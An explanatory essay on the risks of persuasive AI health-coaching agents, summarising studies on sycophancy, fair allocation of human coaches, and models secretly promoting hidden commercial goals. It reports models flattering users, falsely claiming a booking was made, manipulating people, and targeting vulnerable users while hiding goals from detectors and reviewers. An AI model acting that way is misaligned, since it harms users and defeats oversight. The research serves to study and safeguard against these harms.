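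The remedies that Williams and colleagues tried worked only partly. Mixing in examples of safe behaviour, up to three-quarters of the training data, hardly reduced the harmful advice, but it improved the model's scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. They also used another language model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data. In a setting where a booking tool was broken, the model had originally learned to claim that it had made the booking. With the filter, it learned to talk people out of their trips instead.

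The researchers designed the simulated users to reward bad advice, so the experiments can't show how many real users would. Later evidence suggests that rewarding real users' approval can also encourage bad behaviour. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered people. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company began withdrawing it three days later. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's explanation that a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data had weakened the main one. Good ratings from users had also persuaded the company to launch the update even though some testers had sensed that something was off, according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*. However, the model flattered users in general, and there is no sign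 that it had learned to pick out vulnerable people.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for ones that could distort people's beliefs, or lead them to judge or act against their own values. Even the most common severe risk, that of distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk got a thumbs-up more often than average. A model trained on approval could therefore learn to give more risky replies, though the ratings don't show that approval caused the ones in the study.

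OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* proposes giving more weight to long-term satisfaction, which would help in some cases. Sharma and colleagues found that some people sent a partner or relative a message Claude had drafted and soon regretted it. An agent that asked for another rating the next day would learn about the regret. But most of the people who had acted on false beliefs that Claude had supported still held those beliefs, so they would presumably have given it a good rating the next day too. A health coach should probably treat a thumbs-down as a warning, but not treat a thumbs-up as a reward.

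### Who gets the human coach?

An agent that maximises the average can leave some people worse off without anyone noticing. If a message raises intention by 0.2 for nine people in ten and lowers it by 0.5 for the tenth, the average still rises by 0.13. An agent that hands out something scarce creates a similar problem, because it will give most to the people who add most to the total.

Albers and colleagues examined this with 679 daily smokers and vapers, who talked with Kai in up to five sessions. Each time, Kai proposed one of 37 activities much like Sam's. Between sessions, each participant had a 20 per cent chance of getting a message from one of two human coaches. The coaches, both master's students in psychology, wrote 523 messages, each tailored to what the person had told Kai.

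A message had little or no immediate effect on the effort people reported (0.05 standard deviations). People who had received a message at some point, perhaps several sessions earlier, reported more effort (0.25) and a greater likelihood of returning (0.18). The researchers are nearly certain that the delayed effect on effort is real, but their model doesn't adjust for the session number. Only 20 per cent of people could have had a message by the second session, while about 59 per cent would have had one by the fifth. Ratings of the likelihood of returning also rose between those sessions, from 1.57 to 2.11 on a scale from −5 to 5, perhaps partly because less interested people had left. Some of the delayed effect may therefore reflect differences between early and late sessions.

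The researchers then trained a policy to decide who should get a message, based on how important people thought it was to prepare for quitting, how confident they were, and how much they wanted human feedback. In simulations of 100 rounds, average effort was 6.32 if nobody got messages, 6.97 if everybody always did, and 7.08 with the learned policy. The policy withheld messages from people who thought preparing was very important but either lacked confidence or didn't much want feedback.

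Real programmes don't have the resources to send messages to nearly everyone, so the researchers imagined a coach with time to help about 35 per cent of users each day. When the policy maximised effort alone, it favoured people who were already doing well and wanted feedback. To find out what smokers thought was fair, the researchers asked 449 participants to divide 100 points among principles, which the table groups into five. The last two columns show invented scores for Ben, who is struggling and doesn't want feedback, and Dana, who is doing well and wants it.

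| Principle | Whom it favours | Smokers' weight | Ben | Dana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prognosis | People whose effort would rise most | 31% | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Sickest first | People who would make the least effort without help | 25% | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| First come, first served | People who have waited longest | 22% | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Priority | For example, younger people or those with more value to society | 13% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
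| Autonomy | People who most want feedback | 9% | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Dana gets the message if only prognosis counts. With the smokers' weights, Ben gets it because he scores 0.59 and Dana scores 0.49. The real system works on the same principle, but it adds these terms to the reward and then plans ahead.

In the simulations, a policy based on prognosis alone gave about 80 per cent of its messages to the people who would benefit most. Adding autonomy reduced this to about 50 per cent. Putting the sickest first conflicted with both prognosis and autonomy, because people who made little effort tended to want feedback less and to benefit less from it. Using all the smokers' weights moved messages towards people who were struggling or had waited a long time.

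No choice here is neutral, since maximising effort also favours some people over others. But weights are a poor way to protect someone's right to refuse. Ben didn't want a message, and he got one because other smokers gave autonomy only 9 per cent of the weight. A designer could use weights to share out messages among people who would accept them, and a fixed rule to leave everyone else alone. "Sickest first" also needs care, because here it gives priority to people with the lowest expected effort rather than the worst health. Someone with lung disease who works hard at every activity would go to the back of the queue.

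### Persuasive advice for someone else's benefit

Suppose Anna is short of iron and gets most of her iron from red meat. If the app has no record of this, its advice could be wrong for her, and the better it persuades, the more harm it does. A clinician could approve the messages in advance and list the people who shouldn't receive them. This is practical for a fixed set of messages but much harder when a language model writes each one.

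The advice may also be wrong because someone else profits from it. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 15 language models on 540 everyday decisions, including 90 about health and wellness. They recorded which of two options each model recommended, then secretly instructed it to promote the other. In one case, an airline customer who was short of money asked whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. Without that instruction, the model recommended the refund all 20 times. When it was told to promote the voucher, it recommended the voucher and gave the customer's lack of money as the reason.

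Fourteen of the 15 models followed instructions to push a hidden goal. Among the nine open models, the share of replies that pushed it rose from 13.9 to 54.1 per cent. One model talked a customer out of getting a second opinion before spinal surgery.

To test whether models targeted vulnerable people, the researchers paired each message with one that stated the opposite, such as "Money is not an issue for me right now." They then compared how much a hidden goal increased the share of replies that used each statement as a selling point. If the increase were 18 percentage points for money worries and 8 for the lack of them, the targeting effect would be 10 points. For the open models, it was 10.4 points for money worries and 6.7 for distress. So Anna might get worse advice because she told the app that she was anxious.

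One of the newest models, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, pushed the hidden goal in at most 2.1 per cent of its replies, so developers can evidently train models not to do this. Companies could also be required to register their commercial goals, as Jiang and colleagues suggest, so that auditors would not have to guess them. Software could distinguish exploitative sales talk from ordinary sales talk 83 per cent of the time. But detectors trained only on open sales talk could hardly detect whether a model had a goal when the company had told it to hide one.

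Jiang and colleagues studied what models wrote but didn't study what customers did. They cite an experiment by Sabour and colleagues in which advisers based on GPT-4o had a hidden goal. The odds that people chose the worse option rose five- to eightfold, but people still rated the advisers as helpful.

Effects in health may be weaker. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. In the health studies, people chose between two invented food supplements, one stronger but with more side effects. Some talked with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which secretly favoured one supplement, and others read cards that favoured one. When the researchers told the model to use techniques such as fear and guilt, it reversed more people's preferences than the cards did, but it didn't make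 people significantly more willing to give up part of their bonus for a trial of the supplement. People had never heard of either supplement, so they may have had little reason to pay for one.

### Which safeguards have researchers tested?

Letting users set the goal is the most direct protection against a sponsor. In *Can chatbots help to motivate smoking cessation?*, the chatbot asks permission before giving smokers information, then asks for their own reasons to quit. If they can't think of any, it offers common ones and lets them choose. The study concerned people's engagement and their relationship with the chatbot, not harm. This design wouldn't protect someone whose own goal is dangerous.

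Forbidding an action works only if the designer has thought of it and the agent can't find a substitute. The model with the broken booking tool found one. Akbulut and colleagues told one version of their model not to deceive people or invent facts. In the studies on public policy, 8.8 per cent of its replies still contained an appeal to fear or another manipulative technique, compared with 30.3 per cent for the version told to use such techniques. Limiting the agent to a short list of approved messages is stricter, because it can't invent anything.

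| Safeguard | Main weakness | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Goals set by the user | The user's own goal may be harmful | Chatbots exist, but the smoking study above didn't focus on harm |
| Forbidden actions | The agent may find a substitute | Williams and colleagues tested filters in simulation, with mixed results |
| Fairness terms in the reward | They can outweigh a refusal | Albers and colleagues tested them in simulation only |
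| Neutral default under uncertainty | It gives up some benefit | Experiments have compared neutral messages with matched ones, but apparently not within a learned policy |
| Human review | Reviewers can miss a hidden goal | Jiang and colleagues had two people judge 50 replies for one |
| Trials that measure harm | Rare harms need very large trials | Akbulut and colleagues measured manipulation, but not by a trained health coach |

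The two people who looked for hidden goals were right 56 and 66 per cent of the time, while guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. Reviewers would probably do better at spotting dangerous medical advice, because it is visible in the text. Reviewers would also have to read what users had said in confidence, so users should know this beforehand.

Wrong guesses about people's psychology can do more harm than right guesses do good, and a neutral default would limit that harm. If a wrong guess could also frighten someone, the agent should be even more certain before it sends a warning.

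Researchers have to run trials that measure what happens to people, including their anxiety, eating and reasons for leaving, because counting manipulative phrases is not enough. In the public policy studies, one model used these phrases more than three times as often as the other but was not significantly more persuasive. Researchers can measure some of these effects without putting anyone in danger, as Akbulut and colleagues did by inventing the supplements and explaining the deception afterwards.

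Trials will still miss rare harms. If none of 679 people in a trial came to serious harm, the true rate could be as high as about one in 230. In an app with a million users, that would be more than 4,000 people, so its makers would need to keep looking for harm after release.
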